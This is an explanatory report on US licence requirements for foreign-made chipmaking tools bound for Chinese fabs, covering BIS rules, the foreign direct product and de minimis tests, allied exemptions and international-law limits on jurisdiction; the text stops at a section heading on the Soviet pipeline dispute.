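# US licence requirements for foreign chipmaking tools sold to and serviced in Chinese factories

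## Chipmaking tools, Chinese factories and the rules they face now

The United States can require a foreign company to obtain an American licence before it ships a chipmaking machine to China, even if the machine has never been in the United States. The buyers are fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Few companies know how to build the equipment fabs need, and the leading toolmakers are American, Dutch and Japanese. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, draws on figures the companies supplied and says that five of them took $38 billion from Chinese customers in 2024, or 39% of their worldwide revenue. China's own toolmakers remain small. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a late 2024 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts their share of equipment sales in China at 9.6% for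 2023 and cites an outside estimate of 15%.

The United States aims to keep China from making the advanced chips used in artificial intelligence and modern weapons. It has mostly let China keep equipping factories to make simpler chips for cars and appliances. Many machines can make both kinds, which complicates this policy.

### How a fab uses its tools

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern fabs. Circuits go onto it one layer at a time. For each layer, a deposition machine first covers the disc with a film of metal or insulator, sometimes only a few atoms thick. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are major suppliers of these machines, as is the Dutch company ASM International for the thinnest films. Tokyo Electron also makes the track, the machine that then spreads a light-sensitive coating over the film.

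The next step is lithography, in which a machine shines light through a patterned plate and a stack of lenses that shrink the pattern and project it onto the coating. A chemical developer then washes away part of the coating, leaving a stencil. ASML, in the Netherlands, has about 83% of the lithography market. Canon and Nikon of Japan sell mostly older types, and no American company competes seriously.

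An etching machine then cuts through the gaps in the stencil into the film below, usually with a plasma. Lam, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials all make these machines. Inspection tools detect defects and measure whether the new layer lines up with the one beneath. KLA, an American company, specialises in these tools and competes with Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron in some products. After cleaning, the wafer repeats the cycle dozens of times, and a mistake at any step can ruin it.

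The machines also wear out and drift from their settings. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate tools, swap parts and do preventive maintenance, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026) describes. For the purposes of export rules, servicing also includes installation, software and the supply of spare parts.

### Why older lithography machines matter

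Chipmakers label each generation of chips by its "node", a number in nanometres (nm) that once gave the size of a physical feature and now only roughly indicates how advanced the chip is. US rules count logic chips as advanced-node at 16/14 nm and below. Among memory chips, they count NAND flash, which stores data, as advanced-node at 128 layers or more, and DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a density equivalent to roughly 18 nm or finer.

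How fine a line a lithography machine can print follows from a short formula:

smallest line width = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ reflects how well the fab has tuned its process (for a single exposure of regular lines, it cannot go below 0.25). DUV immersion lithography uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With k₁ at 0.28, the narrowest line is 40 nm wide. With gaps of the same width, the lines repeat every 80 nm. The finest metal lines on a typical 7 nm chip must repeat about every 40 nm. EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm, can print those in one exposure, but no EUV machine has gone to China.

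A fab without EUV can still make very fine lines by dividing the pattern. In the simplest version, it prints every second line, etches those lines into a hard film, recoats the wafer, shifts the pattern by 40 nm and prints the missing lines. Another method needs only one main exposure. The fab prints a set of temporary lines, deposits a thin film over them, etches the film so that it remains only on their side walls, and then removes the temporary lines. Each original line yields two thinner ones, and a second round yields four. Deposition and etching machines do most of the extra work in this method, which is one reason why controls on lithography alone don't stop fabs from making such fine lines.

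Every added pass takes time and increases scrap, because it adds steps and chances for a defect, and its pattern must land within a few nanometres of the first. Still, by 2023 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was using the method to make chips at least as advanced as 7 nm for Huawei, the country's leading chip designer.

Export controls on ASML's immersion machines vary by model. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i can make chips at the 5 nm node and in some cases 3 nm, though probably with many failed chips. The Dutch government restricted their export to China in late 2023. The older NXT:1980i can also make 7 nm chips, but the US required a licence for it only when the buyer was one of a small set of advanced fabs. Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. In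 ASML's 2024 financial year, 70% of the immersion machines it sold went to China, up from 26% two years earlier. The buyers said the machines were for less advanced fabs, but order figures don't show whether they all stayed there.

### What a licence requirement stops

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale. The seller's application states what the item is, who will receive it and how it will be used. In the United States, the application goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS can approve the application, deny it, return it without a decision or leave it pending.

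A requirement to apply for a licence is therefore less strict than a ban. How much less depends on the licensing policy, the standard by which BIS judges applications. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each sale on its facts, and a seller with a plausible civilian customer has a fair chance of approval. Under a presumption of denial, the seller must give BIS a reason to make an exception. Under a policy of denial, the seller has almost no room to argue for an exception.

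SMIC's record shows how many tool sales can be approved under the mildest of these rules. In December 2020, BIS put the company on its Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that may receive specified items only under licence. It applied a presumption of denial only to tools "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and reviewed other chipmaking tools case by case. Over the next four years, one toolmaker filed 196 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110, denied 22 and returned 32, while another 32 were still pending at the time of the committee's review. The approvals made up 83% of the applications that were either approved or denied. A second toolmaker filed 66 applications and received 39 approvals and 5 denials. The committee thinks it very unlikely that the approved items were advanced tools, so these figures reflect how SMIC equipped its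 ordinary production more than how it equipped its 7 nm lines.

Leaving a licence application undecided can have the same effect as denying it. ASML applied in 2023 and 2024 for US licences to send items to two Chinese chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had neither approved nor formally denied any of the applications the committee saw.

Rules also differ in which buyers they cover. A countrywide control applies to any buyer in China, while a facility-based control applies only when the item or service goes to particular fabs or their owners. A company can therefore comply with a facility-based control and still sell the same machine to a fab that the control doesn't cover.

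### US controls since October 2022

The US government intervened in individual cases before it wrote general rules. According to CSIS, it persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel a licence for an EUV machine that SMIC had ordered.

The general rules date from 7 October 2022, when BIS imposed a countrywide licence requirement on certain tools essential to advanced-node chips, and a further requirement on items within US jurisdiction going to fabs that develop or make such chips. Its US-person rule also restricted what US citizens, residents and companies could do to support those fabs, whatever the origin of the goods. Before that rule, American toolmakers could help advanced Chinese fabs plan their layout, install and repair machines, and troubleshoot faults. Industry sources told CSIS that this help sometimes included contract research on the chipmaking process.

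Many companies objected that the United States had acted alone and that foreign tools outside its control would undercut the rules. They wanted the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to secure agreement first in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the forum where the United States and its partners coordinate export controls. BIS replied in its revised rule of October 2023, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, that the security concern was too urgent to wait and that it was acting in anticipation of such an agreement. The revised rule covered more types of tool and extended US jurisdiction to some foreign lithography machines if they contained any controlled US content, by setting the usual minimum share (the de minimis threshold) at zero. It also changed the restrictions on US persons to avoid unduly hindering Americans who work for companies based in closely allied countries,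 such as ASML and Tokyo Electron.

On 2 December 2024 BIS tightened its controls further, adding 140 companies to the Entity List under a presumption of denial, as Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* set out that month. It also extended the foreign direct product (FDP) rule, which applies US controls to foreign-made goods produced with American technology, to many more chipmaking tools. A new control category covered tools that serve both old and new nodes, and some that improve multiple exposure with DUV machines. Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries were exempt from the new FDP controls on tools, but South Korea and Singapore, which make tools or parts and had no equivalent controls, were not. Rhodium Group saw the exemptions as a way to put pressure on allies, who could keep their own licensing so long as they matched the American rules. It expected Dutch and Japanese measures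 to follow, possibly on repair as well.

The tool rules have changed much less since then. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed company. It suspended that rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters telling several companies to halt certain shipments to two fabs of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Such letters bind only their recipients and need no formal rulemaking. *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a Reuters report published in The Standard, relied on unnamed sources, who believed that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA were among the recipients. The report added that Hua Hong might be able to replace their tools with foreign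 or Chinese ones.

The next major BIS rule, in November 2026, did not deal with chipmaking tools. The changes listed in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, concern advanced chips, the firms that design and package them, and the data centres that rent them out.

### Where American and allied rules part

The table shows how the rules apply to each group of companies. The entries for October 2025 come from the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US body that was arguing for tighter controls and describing Dutch and Japanese rules as an outsider. The entries on allied servicing come from ChinaTalk.

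| | New tools sold countrywide | Tools sold to listed fabs | Servicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US firms** | Licence needed for more than three dozen tools used only for advanced production; many others need none (October 2025) | Licence needed for all items under US jurisdiction (October 2025); letters also halt some shipments to two Hua Hong fabs (April 2026) | Licence needed to support fabs that make advanced-node chips (October 2025) |
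| **Dutch firms** | No EUV sales; Dutch limits on the NXT:2000i and newer immersion models since late 2023; NXT:1980i still open to most fabs (October 2025) | Limits on specified tools for some buyers; no general match for the US list (October 2025) | Allowed, even in fabs that make advanced-node chips (2026) |
| **Japanese firms** | National controls similar to the US countrywide ones (October 2025) | Limits on specified tools for some buyers; no general match for the US list (October 2025) | Allowed, even in fabs that make advanced-node chips (2026) |

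The three governments agree most closely in the first column. All of them block the most advanced machines from entering China, but they disagree over older ones. They differ more in the other two columns, and the sales figures reflect this. In 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time of sale, 56% less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion of equipment in 2024 and ASML sold them $2.98 billion, and the two toolmakers' combined sales to these companies had more than tripled since 2022.

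The committee counted companies on three US lists, two of which (for investment and military links) do not by themselves trigger an export licence, and it alleged no breach of any law. ASML has no American rivals in lithography, so it took little business from US companies. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, so the complaint about lost sales is stronger in its case. Even so, CSIS found that the American companies' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, with the 2024 figure an estimate. The gap in the rules matters more for what Chinese factories can still use than for lost sales, because a fab that American engineers may not enter can still have its Dutch and Japanese machines repaired by the companies that built them.

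In *Protecting the Foundation*, his November 2025 testimony to Congress, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argued that US controls had slowed China but that allies were undoing some of the effect by continuing to supply tools, parts and servicing (McGuire, 2025). He recommended suspending the allies' exemption until their controls fully match. The MATCH Act, introduced in both chambers in April 2026, would turn that idea into law. It would give allies 150 days to match US controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, after which Washington would apply its own to their companies. Stan (2026) reported in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* that on 8 December 2026 the Act's text appeared in both the House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill.

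Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and said that existing rules and agreements made it unnecessary, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). His trade minister flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it, with a vote possible that week. The United States has been asking the Netherlands and Japan to align their rules with its own since the first general controls of 2022. It could keep asking or close the gap with its own law.

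## Establishing US jurisdiction over a tool built abroad

The government's main power over these sales comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018 as part of an annual defence bill. The Act makes it US policy to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US security. It lets the government keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them and forbid unlicensed shipments. It also covers reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use inside a foreign country).

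*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that did most to bring foreign chipmaking tools under US control, rests on these powers. It took effect on 2 December 2024, three days before it appeared in the Federal Register, and companies had until 31 December to comply with most of its provisions on tools. The Act exempts export rules from the usual notice and comment requirements, so BIS did not have to consult the public first and could narrow or withdraw the rule just as quickly.

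The Act covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has largely decided for itself which foreign-made items those are. BIS argues that the Act's purpose includes restricting the products of US technology, software and commodities, and that a foreign machine can be such a product. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the version of 7 April 2026, states that the listed categories show how far BIS has used its authority and don't define the limits of that authority. A toolmaker could argue in a US court that one chip isn't enough to establish jurisdiction over a whole machine. A statute that named the machines would make that argument harder, which is one practical reason to put a mandate in law.

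### Why the controls follow the machine

The EAR attach mainly to items and stay with them across borders. Everything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, even goods passing through on their way between two foreign countries. So is everything of US origin, wherever it is. If a fab in Taiwan buys an American etching machine and sells it years later to a fab in China, the second sale is a reexport under US rules, although neither party is American. (The US-person rule follows people instead.)

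A machine built in the Netherlands from Dutch parts and designs would be outside US jurisdiction. Two sets of rules can bring a foreign-built machine under it. The de minimis rule counts the controlled US parts in the machine, while the foreign direct product rules cover US technology, software and equipment used to make the machine or something inside it. The Bureau of Industry and Security needs both because know-how used to design or build a machine doesn't count as US content in the de minimis calculation. A toolmaker could work entirely from American designs and still have zero US content under that rule if it bought every part in Europe.

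If an item is subject to the EAR, the seller has to check the item, destination, buyer and use against the rest of the regulations, and many sales turn out not to need a licence. BIS can therefore claim jurisdiction over far more machines than it wants to require licences for, as it did in December 2024.

### The foreign direct product test

The April 2026 text contains thirteen foreign direct product (FDP) rules, including one that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used against Huawei in 2020. The rules cover different goods and buyers, but they share a structure that a seller can work through in order.

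The seller first classifies the product. BIS's control list gives each type of item a classification number, and most FDP rules specify the numbers they cover. Such a rule does not apply to a machine with any other number, however much American technology went into the machine.

The next step is to identify the American input. In the simplest case, the machine is itself the "direct product" of listed US technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's chart of the rules, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), defines a direct product as the immediate product of using that technology or software, including a process or service. A machine built from controlled American design files would qualify.

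A machine also falls under the rule if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is a direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment. For chipmaking tools, the listed technology and software are mostly for making chipmaking equipment, so an ordinary American forklift or lathe in the factory would not bring the factory's output under the rule.

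The seller then checks where the machine is going. Some FDP rules apply to any buyer in certain countries, while others apply only when a particular kind of organisation takes part in the deal.

The last element is the seller's knowledge of that destination or buyer. Under the EAR, knowledge includes having reason to know, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking. The December 2024 rule added eight "red flags", warning signs that a seller must resolve before going ahead. One is an order from a distributor with no factory for a machine that suppliers normally customise and install for the user. Another is a new customer whose senior engineers also work for a company on the Entity List. A third is a bridge or tunnel linking an ordinary fab to one that makes advanced-node chips. The seller must then treat the two as a single facility unless BIS has issued an opinion clearing the ordinary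 one.

### How one chip brings in a whole machine

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), in the older version in force in November 2024, required the finished item to be a direct product of US technology or to come from a plant that was. This left a large gap, because a chip made on American equipment could meet that test while a Dutch or Singaporean machine containing the chip might not, since the American equipment had made only the chip.

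BIS found that Chinese organisations of concern were still buying foreign-built tools that depended on US technology, in some cases because of the chips that ran them. It therefore expanded its rules so that a tool can also fall under US jurisdiction if it contains something made by a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself a direct product of listed US technology or software.

Suppose an American company designs an etching machine and builds it in Malaysia. A Taiwanese fab uses it to make a controller chip, and a toolmaker in Singapore puts the chip in its own deposition machine. The etching machine is a direct product of US technology, the chip is a product of the etching machine, and the deposition machine contains the chip. If the other conditions are met, the deposition machine is subject to the EAR, even though no American company sold anything to the toolmaker and the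 chip may have cost only a few dollars.

Chips easily meet the test, because making a chip includes assembling, testing and packaging it as well as processing the wafer, and American equipment at any of those stages can be enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded from supply-chain data that US tools are so common in chip factories that any chip can be presumed to have been made with at least one. It therefore made even one chip in a covered tool a red flag, and almost every modern chipmaking tool needs chips to run. In theory a seller can show that its chips don't meet the test, but the burden of proof is on the seller.

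BIS put this test into two new FDP rules.

The equipment rule covers tools that BIS regards as used only for advanced-node chips or designed specifically for them. It applies to any buyer in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In licensing terms, it supports a countrywide control.

**The footnote 5 rule** covers most other chipmaking tools, including many that ordinary fabs use every day. BIS attaches "footnote 5" to the Entity List entries of organisations that it thinks support, or could support, China's advanced-node production. The rule applies only if one of these organisations is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user, or if the tool will go into equipment that one of them has ordered.

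By April 2026, BIS had widened the second rule to cover tools for any factory in China that makes advanced-node logic chips or DRAM, even if the owner is not on the Entity List. The added wording does not cover factories that make only NAND flash. The rule's text also covers companies at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS had suspended that part until 9 November 2026 and has since extended the suspension.

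### When any US content is enough

The de minimis rule normally works by share of value. For goods going to China, a foreign-made machine stays outside the EAR if controlled US content makes up 25% or less of its price:

US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished machine × 100

A US part counts as "controlled" only if it would need a licence to go to China on its own. The toolmaker classifies each US part to determine this, leaving out licence requirements that depend on who the buyer is. A machine could therefore be half American by value and still have a low controlled share, if most of the American parts can go to China without a licence. The toolmaker values the parts at the market price where it builds the machine, and the machine at the market price where it sells it. For cheap transfers between affiliated companies, it must adjust the price to what an unrelated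 customer would pay.

The December 2024 rule set the threshold at zero in two cases that match the new FDP rules. A tool covered by the equipment rule is subject to US jurisdiction, whatever its share of US content, if it contains a US-origin chip on the control list and is going to China. The same applies to other controlled chipmaking tools with such a chip if they are going to a footnote 5 organisation. By April 2026, it also applied if the seller knew that a Chinese facility would use the tools to make advanced-node logic or DRAM.

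These zero thresholds apply only to tools that contain an American chip. A foreign machine with an expensive American laser and no American chips would still get the 25% threshold. The FDP test instead requires a chip that American equipment helped to make, wherever the chip comes from. BIS has both rules so that it treats tools with American chips no more leniently than tools with foreign chips made on American equipment.

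An older zero threshold, from October 2023, covers some less advanced DUV immersion machines when they will be used to make advanced-node logic chips, whether or not the machines themselves contain a chip. It does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put that type on its own control list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, so this threshold no longer affects exports from either country.

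### How the exemption switches the licence off

As written, these tests cover almost every modern chipmaking tool sold to China's advanced fabs. Yet BIS expected the whole December 2024 rule, which also introduced controls on memory chips, to add only 75 licence applications a year. The exemption partly explains why the number is so small.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Under the equipment rule, a company located in one of them can ship a covered tool to China without a US licence, unless the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. This exemption applies regardless of where the tool was built. Similarly, the footnote 5 rule does not require licences for exports from those countries, except by Chinese-owned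 exporters.

BIS justified the list by noting that these governments belong to multilateral export control groups and have the legal authority to control the relevant tools. They do not have to use that authority, so a country can stay on the list without matching a single US decision. Critics of the exemption want to fix this weakness.

The exemption mostly removes the licence requirement, not US jurisdiction. A Dutch tool that meets either FDP test is still subject to the EAR, and other provisions can still apply to it, such as General Prohibition Ten, which forbids servicing an item after a known violation. The exception is the zero threshold that goes with the equipment rule. That threshold doesn't apply where the exemption does, so it doesn't bring an exempt Dutch machine under the EAR.

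Because of this design, BIS could end the exemption for Dutch machines just by removing the Netherlands from the list of exempt countries, without needing a new theory of jurisdiction. But under the licence provisions adopted in December 2024, removing it would have less effect than one might expect.

One reason is that the equipment rule has a second exemption, for any country with equivalent controls, meaning that it has the tool on its own control list and applies the same licensing policy as the United States. If the Netherlands came off the list of 33, it would lose its unconditional exemption, but Dutch companies could still avoid a US licence for each type of tool for which the Dutch government met both conditions. They could ask BIS for an opinion on whether a tool qualified.

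The footnote 5 rule would leave a wider gap. The Netherlands is also in Country Group A:5, a broader US list of close partners that includes South Korea. For A:5 countries that are not among the 33, the rule requires licences only for tools in class 3B993, and only if the exporting country lacks equivalent controls on them. These tools can make advanced-node chips but also have ordinary uses, and they include less advanced immersion scanners and some etching and cleaning machines. Class 3B994 covers certain ion implanters and pattern-measuring tools, which Dutch companies could still ship from the Netherlands to a footnote 5 fab without a licence under this rule. South Korean companies can already do the same from South Korea. American companies need licences for both classes.

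Removing a country from the exempt list would affect business inside China more sharply. When a toolmaker whose parent is in an exempt country transfers a tool between users in China, and a footnote 5 organisation is involved, it needs a licence only if the tool is in 3B993. If the parent's country were off the list, the requirement would cover almost the whole range of chipmaking tools. It still wouldn't cover moving a machine from a Chinese warehouse to its intended fab, which doesn't count as a transfer because the user hasn't changed.

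To hold Dutch and American companies to the same rules, a drafter would therefore have to rewrite the licence provisions as well as the list. The drafter would also have to consider what "equivalent" means, since the December 2024 text defines it for the equipment rule but not for the footnote 5 rule.

### A worked example: a €60 million scanner

The figures in this example are invented. A Dutch company sells a lithography scanner for €60 million. The scanner contains €9 million of American parts that would each need a licence to go to China, including one chip on the control list. It also contains chips made with American equipment at fabs in Taiwan and Germany.

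The ordinary de minimis calculation is €9 million ÷ €60 million, or 15%. That is under 25%, so the scanner is outside the EAR on this test. The share depends on the scanner's price as well as its parts, so selling the same scanner for less than €36 million would raise the share above 25%.

The two new rules cover different tools, so the scanner example needs two hypothetical models with the same price and US content. The newer model is precise enough to fall under the equipment rule. The older one is in class 3B993 and falls under the footnote 5 rule.

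The newer scanner is going to a Chinese fab that isn't on any list. It meets the FDP test because it contains chips made with American equipment and the seller knows it is going to China. The sale needs no US licence as long as the Netherlands is on the list of 33 countries. If the Netherlands came off that list, the sale would need a licence unless Dutch controls counted as equivalent. The American chip, at 15%, would then also exceed the zero threshold, but the FDP test would already have established US jurisdiction.

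ASML might well pass the equivalence test for this model. The Netherlands has immersion scanners on its control list, and Chinese orders for ASML's newest models fell to zero by 2024, which suggests that Dutch licensing has been strict. BIS would judge whether the Dutch and US licensing policies are the same.

The older scanner is going to a fab with a footnote 5 designation. The sale again meets the FDP test and the matching zero threshold, but it needs no US licence today because the scanner ships from the Netherlands. After a deletion, it would need one unless Dutch controls on the scanner were equivalent, and the company would have a weaker case for equivalence here. The Dutch government lists this type of machine, but as of October 2025 most Chinese fabs could still buy the similar NXT:1980i. If "equivalent" means the same licensing policy, listing the machine would not be enough.

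Now suppose the company's Singapore subsidiary ships the same two scanners from Singapore, which is neither among the 33 countries nor in Country Group A:5. The newer one needs a US licence unless Singapore has equivalent controls, which it lacked in December 2024. The older one needs a licence whatever Singapore's controls are, because the footnote 5 rule has no exemption for equivalent controls outside Country Group A:5. The subsidiary's Dutch ownership doesn't change either result.

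| Where the scanner ships from | Newer scanner to any Chinese fab (equipment rule) | Older scanner to a footnote 5 fab |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, on the list of 33 | No US licence | No US licence |
| Netherlands, after deletion | Licence, unless Dutch controls are equivalent | Licence, unless Dutch controls are equivalent |
| Singapore | Licence, unless Singapore's controls are equivalent | Licence |

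If the older scanner were going to a fab that made only simple chips and had no link to a footnote 5 organisation, neither new rule would apply. The US share would still be 15%, below the ordinary threshold, so the sale would be outside the EAR under these tests even if the scanner shipped from Singapore. Controlling that sale would require moving the scanner into the equipment rule or writing a new rule.

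### Where the test goes wrong

A toolmaker normally knows who sold it a chip, but it may not know which fab processed the wafer, which company packaged the chip or whose machine tested it. A circuit board bought from a supplier can also hold chips that the toolmaker never chose. Because any chip is presumed to have been produced with US equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not have to prove the history of each one. The presumption also makes the factual part of the test close to a formality. BIS described the prevalence of US tools in chip factories as "significant" but gave no figure. A seller that wanted to rebut the presumption would need records from several companies, some of which might treat their equipment lists as trade secrets.

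BIS offers a model certificate that suppliers can sign to tell customers when an item would fall under an FDP rule. Suppliers don't have to use it, and signing it doesn't end the seller's duty to investigate. In the April 2026 version, the certificate had no entry for either of the December 2024 tool rules, though companies may add their own. The regulations now let BIS tell a company directly that its foreign-made items are subject to the EAR, a power that was not in the November 2024 FDP text. The wording ties these notices to the existing FDP rules, so the power looks better suited to settling doubtful cases than to extending jurisdiction to tools that no rule covers.

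Misclassifying a part or machine can lead a company to apply the wrong rule, and a small measurement error can be enough to change the classification. Nanoimprint machines, which stamp a pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it, fall under the equipment rule if they can align layers to within less than 1.5 nm. Those that align layers to between 1.5 and 4.0 nm are classified under 3B993. A company that measured 1.6 nm when the true figure was 1.4 nm would check for footnote 5 buyers when it should have checked for any buyer in China.

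Misclassifying parts changes the de minimis share. Suppose the scanner in the worked example also has a €7 million American module that the company thought could go to China without a licence. If the module does need one, the controlled content is €16 million and the share is 26.7%, so the scanner is subject to the EAR whoever the buyer is. Conversely, if €4 million of the original €9 million turns out not to need a licence, the share drops to 8.3%. A company can include US software in the calculation only if the software is lightly controlled, and it has to assess more sensitive software separately.

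How much a company gains by redesigning a tool to remove American parts depends on which test it is trying to avoid. With the 26.7% scanner, replacing €1 million of American parts with foreign ones would bring the American share down to exactly 25%, which is within the limit. A share threshold therefore gives companies just above it a reason to make small substitutions. The zero threshold is also easy to avoid in principle, because the 25% threshold applies again once the company replaces each American chip with a foreign one.

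Neither change would take the scanner outside the FDP rules. A replacement chip from Taiwan or Germany would still be presumed to have been made partly with American equipment. To avoid the rules, the company would need chips processed, packaged and tested without any listed American-designed equipment, and it would have to check its own factory equipment too. Even then, a machine developed with controlled US software could be a direct product of that software.

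For anyone designing a mandate, the FDP approach has an advantage over a value threshold because a toolmaker can't escape it by replacing only some of the American parts. But it also gives a toolmaker that wants to leave US jurisdiction a reason to remove all of them, however much business its American suppliers lose. While the exemption lasts, these rules give a Dutch company little reason to start. Removing the Netherlands from the list of exempt countries would give it one, although a complete redesign would probably take years and depend on chip factories that the toolmaker doesn't control.

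## Checking whether international law allows it

A US licence requirement for Dutch-built machines could be valid in American courts and still violate international law. A Dutch court could also refuse to honour it, whatever an American judge had decided. Anyone drafting such a requirement has to check all three points, because different law governs each and the question of international law may never come before a judge.

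### When a state may regulate conduct abroad

A state can make rules for almost anything inside its own territory. To regulate foreigners abroad, it needs a "genuine connection" to the people, property or conduct involved. This requirement is part of customary international law, which develops from what states do and what they accept from each other as lawful. Lawyers recognise several grounds for such a connection, and four could matter when a Dutch company ships a Dutch-built scanner to a chip factory in China.

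The most basic ground for jurisdiction is territory. It extends to acts that begin abroad and end on the state's own soil, such as a shot fired across a border. The scanner is shipped from the Netherlands to China, so the sale itself doesn't qualify. The United States can still stop American parts from leaving the country. William Dodge, an American law professor, accepts such controls as territorial in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* (2023). He also cites legal scholars who argue that foreigners have no right under international law to enter the US market. Washington may therefore be free to cut off a Dutch company's American supplies even if it has no right to require licences for the company's exports.

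Under the nationality principle, a state can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice tied a company's nationality mainly to its place of incorporation and registered office. A company incorporated in the Netherlands is therefore Dutch, even if Americans own many of its shares. The United States can regulate the company's American employees and US-incorporated subsidiaries, but this power does not give it authority over the Dutch parent.

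A third ground, effects within the United States, comes from American antitrust cases. If companies abroad fix prices and American customers pay more as a result, US law can apply to the agreement, provided the effect is direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable. A scanner would harm the United States only if the fab used it to make advanced chips, the chips went into a weapon or military AI system, and China used that system against American interests. Each step is plausible, but the harm is hard to call a direct effect of the sale.

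The protective principle offers the best argument. It lets a state act against foreign conduct that threatens its security or other vital interests, and the usual examples are espionage and counterfeiting. Joop Voetelink, who teaches law at the Netherlands Defence Academy, argues in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (2023) that it can justify the foreign direct product (FDP) rules. He points to the US concern that advanced chips would improve China's weapons and military decisions. He adds that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to pass civilian technology to its armed forces.

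Dodge disagrees. He finds that none of the traditional grounds supports the FDP rules, and he doubts that the origin of technology is a genuine connection. Nagel (2023) likewise argues in *Unilateral Extraterritorial Sanctions* that such sanctions go beyond the traditional grounds.

Voetelink's reservations make his argument weaker than his conclusion suggests. He calls it "a big step" from espionage to the development of AI, and says the broad China rules of 2022 are hard to reconcile with the protective principle. A year earlier, he had concluded in *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* (Voetelink, 2022) that the principle could not justify most US export control rules.

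The American Law Institute's current summary of US foreign relations law describes the principle as covering conduct "directed against the security of the United States". Selling a scanner to a fab that supplies China's military comes much closer to that description than selling one to a fab that makes chips for cars. The principle therefore supports a control on specific fabs better than a countrywide one, unless the machine has almost no use outside advanced production.

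The stated purpose of the controls also affects how convincing the security justification is. In November 2025 the United States suspended its rule on companies owned by listed firms in a deal in which China eased limits on rare earth exports. An opponent could ask why a measure vital to security could be bargained away. Supporters of the MATCH Act also argue that it would be fair to American toolmakers. If Congress puts that argument in the statute, the security justification will be less convincing.

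### Whether US law can follow US technology

The US government has long claimed jurisdiction over American goods and technology after they leave the country, and over some of the products that foreigners make with them. In 1982 its lawyers argued that technology was still being "exported" as long as a foreign company used it under licence. On that view, a ban on selling the resulting machines restricted an American export. Perlow (1983), in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*, found this hard to reconcile with the government's own regulations, which treated an export as a single event, occurring when someone sends or reveals the information.

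Current US law expressly covers reexports, and its regulations cover direct products, so the government no longer has to interpret "export" as broadly, but this doesn't give it a basis for jurisdiction under international law. The European Communities (1982), in *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R*, stated the main objection: "Goods and technology do not have any nationality." People and companies do, but a Dutch machine doesn't become American because a state can trace its design. The comments cited court decisions from Hong Kong and Antwerp as confirmation that US jurisdiction did not extend to American goods after they had been unloaded in another country. Voetelink agrees with the objection, so he relies on the protective principle instead.

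Another defence is that foreign companies agree to the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), US technology sales and licences had required a clause binding the buyer to US export rules since the early 1950s. Voetelink thinks such clauses may explain why allies have seldom protested, because the foreign buyer has accepted the restriction by contract, even if it had little choice. The European Communities argued, however, that a private contract can't enlarge a government's powers under international law. Nor can a company give up its own government's right to object.

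Contractual consent does little to justify the newest foreign direct product (FDP) rules. A Dutch toolmaker that buys a controller chip from a Taiwanese supplier may have signed nothing that mentions US law, and the chip's link to the United States is a machine used to make it in another company's factory.

### The Soviet pipeline dispute

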